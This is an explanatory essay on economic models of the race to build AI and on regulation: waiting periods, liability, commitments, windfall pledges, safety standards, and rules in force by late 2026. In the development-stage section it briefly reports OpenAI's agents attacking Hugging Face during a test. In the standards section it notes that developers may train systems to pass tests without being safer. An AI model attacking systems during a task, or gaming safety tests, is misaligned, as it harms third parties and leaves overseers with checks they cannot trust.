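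Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes AI less safe. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its system is finished, then waits for a fixed time while regulators review it. Qi assumes that the firm can't improve the system during the wait, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug under review.

In Qi's model, when there is a wait of 0.19 between announcement and release, firms announce at 0.19 so that they can still release at 0.38. Because they stop development earlier, quality falls from 0.32 to 0.17 and welfare falls from −0.587 to −1.144.

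The equations in the preprint's appendix give a different answer. If the wait is Δ and a firm announces at time a, the leader's payoff is

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × α

The follower's payoff contains the same factor, e^(−rΔ). The wait therefore reduces the value of leading and following in the same proportion, so the two are still equally profitable at a = 0.38. Qi cancels this factor but then concludes that firms announce at 0.38 − Δ, which doesn't follow.

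By these equations, firms under the waiting period announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with product quality unchanged. Welfare is about −0.58, almost the same as with no rule, so the waiting period is nearly useless.

If firms could keep working during the wait, they would have a reason to announce early. A firm could announce an unfinished system at 0.19 and release it at 0.38 with the usual quality. Qi expects a delay to improve quality in this case, but that happens only if the wait is longer than 0.38. A firm can't announce before it starts work, so a wait that long would push its release past 0.38.

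Freezing a system during review can still do harm, because a developer that discovers a fault can't fix the fault until the review ends. The main model leaves this out. Under a standard, the developer can keep working on the system until it passes.

Qi's example of a mandatory delay is China, where, since August 2023, generative AI services have had to complete an algorithm filing and pass a security assessment before release. If the regulator can refuse a system, the review both delays release and sets a minimum standard.

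### Liability

Liability resembles the tax, except that the firm pays only if an accident happens. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a lone firm chooses the socially best release date when

external harm / liability = external benefit / profit

External harm is the damage a developer doesn't pay for, and external benefit is what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Suppose a safe system earns its developer 100 and gives customers another 300, while an unsafe one does 1,880 of damage. The developer should then pay 470, which makes the external harm (1,410) three times its liability, just as the external benefit is three times its profit. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit.

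With the right liability, the choices that maximize two firms' joint profit are also best for society, but the firms may still race. In the earlier example with perfect private tests, an unsafe release cost a firm with the whole market 470, and both firms could still rush. Raising that cost would stop the rush at just above 528 if the two systems' risks were independent, and at just above 560 if the systems were identical. But liability that high would make a lone firm delay some releases that would benefit society.

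Choi and colleagues would instead reduce the first-mover advantage and make developers' technology less alike. They suggest public support for open-weight models, and more computing power and data for academic researchers. These policies would also increase competition. But they doubt that governments can change the market enough, especially when fear of missing out drives the race, so they see a case for regulating release directly, as the EU AI Act does.

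Liability may also help firms slow down during development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that bear some of society's losses find it easier to hold development to the pace of safety research, and there are fewer cases in which they always race. Faster safety research doesn't always end a race. If the danger grows steadily as firms get further ahead of safety research, they can get stuck racing even when that research moves almost as fast as they do.

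### Rules for the development stage

A release standard comes too late to stop harm during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four policies for the race to AGI: consolidation, resource regulation, commitments and a cautious public developer. Consolidation conflicts with antitrust. Supporting developers may conflict with it too, because extra resources make AGI safer only when few developers compete. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could therefore limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

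Firms' commitments to put less into speed can lower risk without reducing the number of competitors. In the simplified version of the model used earlier, two firms each put 20 percent of their resources into speed. If one commits to 10 percent, the other does best by cutting its own share to about 15 percent, and the risk of disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent. The expected payoff of the firm that commits also rises, from 0.20 to 0.22.

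Gan is less optimistic about a developer acting alone. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

A cautious public developer adds a competitor, but it can also encourage private firms to take more care, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the simplified example, this depends on whether the private firms benefit if the public project succeeds. Suppose the project and two private firms each have the same resources, and the project puts 10 percent of its resources into speed. If the project's success is worth nothing to the private firms, they raise the share they put into speed to 22 percent, and the risk of disaster barely changes. If its success gives each firm half the value of winning, they cut that share to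 19 percent, and the risk falls to 17 percent.

The pledge in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also leaves the number of firms alone. The winner gives away part of its profits, so losing to it matters less. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this works like lower enmity, which falls by the factor

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where τ is the share pledged and d is how bad firms consider the donations, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If firms pledge half their profits and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With three teams that know each other's capabilities and μ at 1, the risk of disaster then falls from 53 to 34 percent. Removing one team without a pledge would lower it only to 42 percent.

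The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so no firm would risk its profits alone. But the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

Another option in Gan's model is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research adds danger at all of them, so each has reason to consider the full danger its research creates. They slow to the pace that maximizes their joint profit without having to agree on a speed. In practice, developers would keep some findings secret or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

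Requiring more safety research achieves less without a limit on the speed of development. If every developer puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 to about 54 percent. If developers also keep to a common pace, it falls to about 4 percent.

### What could go wrong with a standard

In Qi's example, a regulator does not need to set the standard very precisely. Any standard that firms can meet at a date between 2.0 and 3.5 gives welfare of at least 0.67, compared with 0.705 at the best date. Deciding what to measure is harder, because Qi's standard measures quality, and higher quality does not mean greater safety if more capable systems are more dangerous. A real standard would have to measure safety, and developers may train their systems to pass the test without making them safer in use.

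Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards needed for the AI Act. If developers don't know what they must achieve, a standard may only delay them.

Compliance costs could also drive out smaller companies. A $100 million testing program adds 1 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on training, but triples the costs of one that spends $50 million. A new company must also fund itself for longer before its first sale. If one unit of time in Qi's example is a year, a company that spends $500 million a year needs about $190 million to reach a release at 0.38 years and $1.3 billion to reach one at 2.64 years.

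A standard could thus concentrate the market it was supposed to keep open. In Qi's model this would not make AI less safe, because the standard fixes the release date regardless of the number of firms. But customers would still lose, as in the earlier merger example, where going from three developers to two cost them $19 billion a year.

The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or by exempting small developers whose systems pose little danger. The EU AI Act applies some duties only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Qi cites an Epoch AI count of over 30 such models from 12 developers by mid-2025, so these duties cover more than the three leading companies.

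Incumbents' support for regulation doesn't prove that they want to keep newcomers out, though they may try to shape the standard to do so, as critics of the antitrust waiver fear. In Qi's example, two firms held to the best standard earn 0.357 each, compared with 0.215 if they race, so even firms with no concern for safety and no fear of newcomers would want the standard. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that common rules can relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. It would be better evidence of a biased standard if a small company's safe product couldn't pass at a reasonable cost.

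Foreign rivals may not have to follow the standard. Suppose the standard binds only one of the two equally fast firms in Qi's example. The foreign firm no longer has to race, so it waits until 2.40, as a lone firm would. The domestic firm releases at 2.64 and takes 30 percent of the market. It earns 0.214, almost exactly what it would have earned in an unregulated race.

This reassuring result no longer holds with two foreign firms, because they race each other. The first release then comes at 0.17, as it would with no standard. This case is probably more realistic, since several Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders.

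A country can require foreign companies to meet its standard before selling there, but those companies can release elsewhere first. Choi and colleagues argue that preventing a global race may require cooperation between the United States and China, similar to American and Soviet cooperation over nuclear weapons.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU AI Act comes closest to Qi's minimum standard. It requires high-risk AI systems to be assessed before sale. According to Qi, it also requires adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models and incident reporting by their developers. But requiring developers to test a model is weaker than requiring the model to reach a set level of safety before release. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

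American states have moved more towards disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. According to Qi, the law that replaced it in 2025, SB 53, requires developers to disclose information but not to meet a quality standard. Disclosure could still support developers' commitments by helping rivals and the public see whether they keep them.

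Illinois has enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). In Qi's terms, a state law like this is a minimum standard if it can stop the release of an unsafe model, but closer to a system for monitoring commitments if it relies on audits or published plans.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have internal teams make sure the controls work, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results.

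The accord lacks the penalties and speed limit that make commitments work in Qi's model, where a promise without a penalty leaves the first release at 0.38. Gan also expects that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up, though the accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

It also sets no minimum for safety research, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out. To enforce a minimum, auditors would have to check how each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. The same check could enforce a limit on capability research. A law could set that limit without the antitrust risk of a private agreement between companies.
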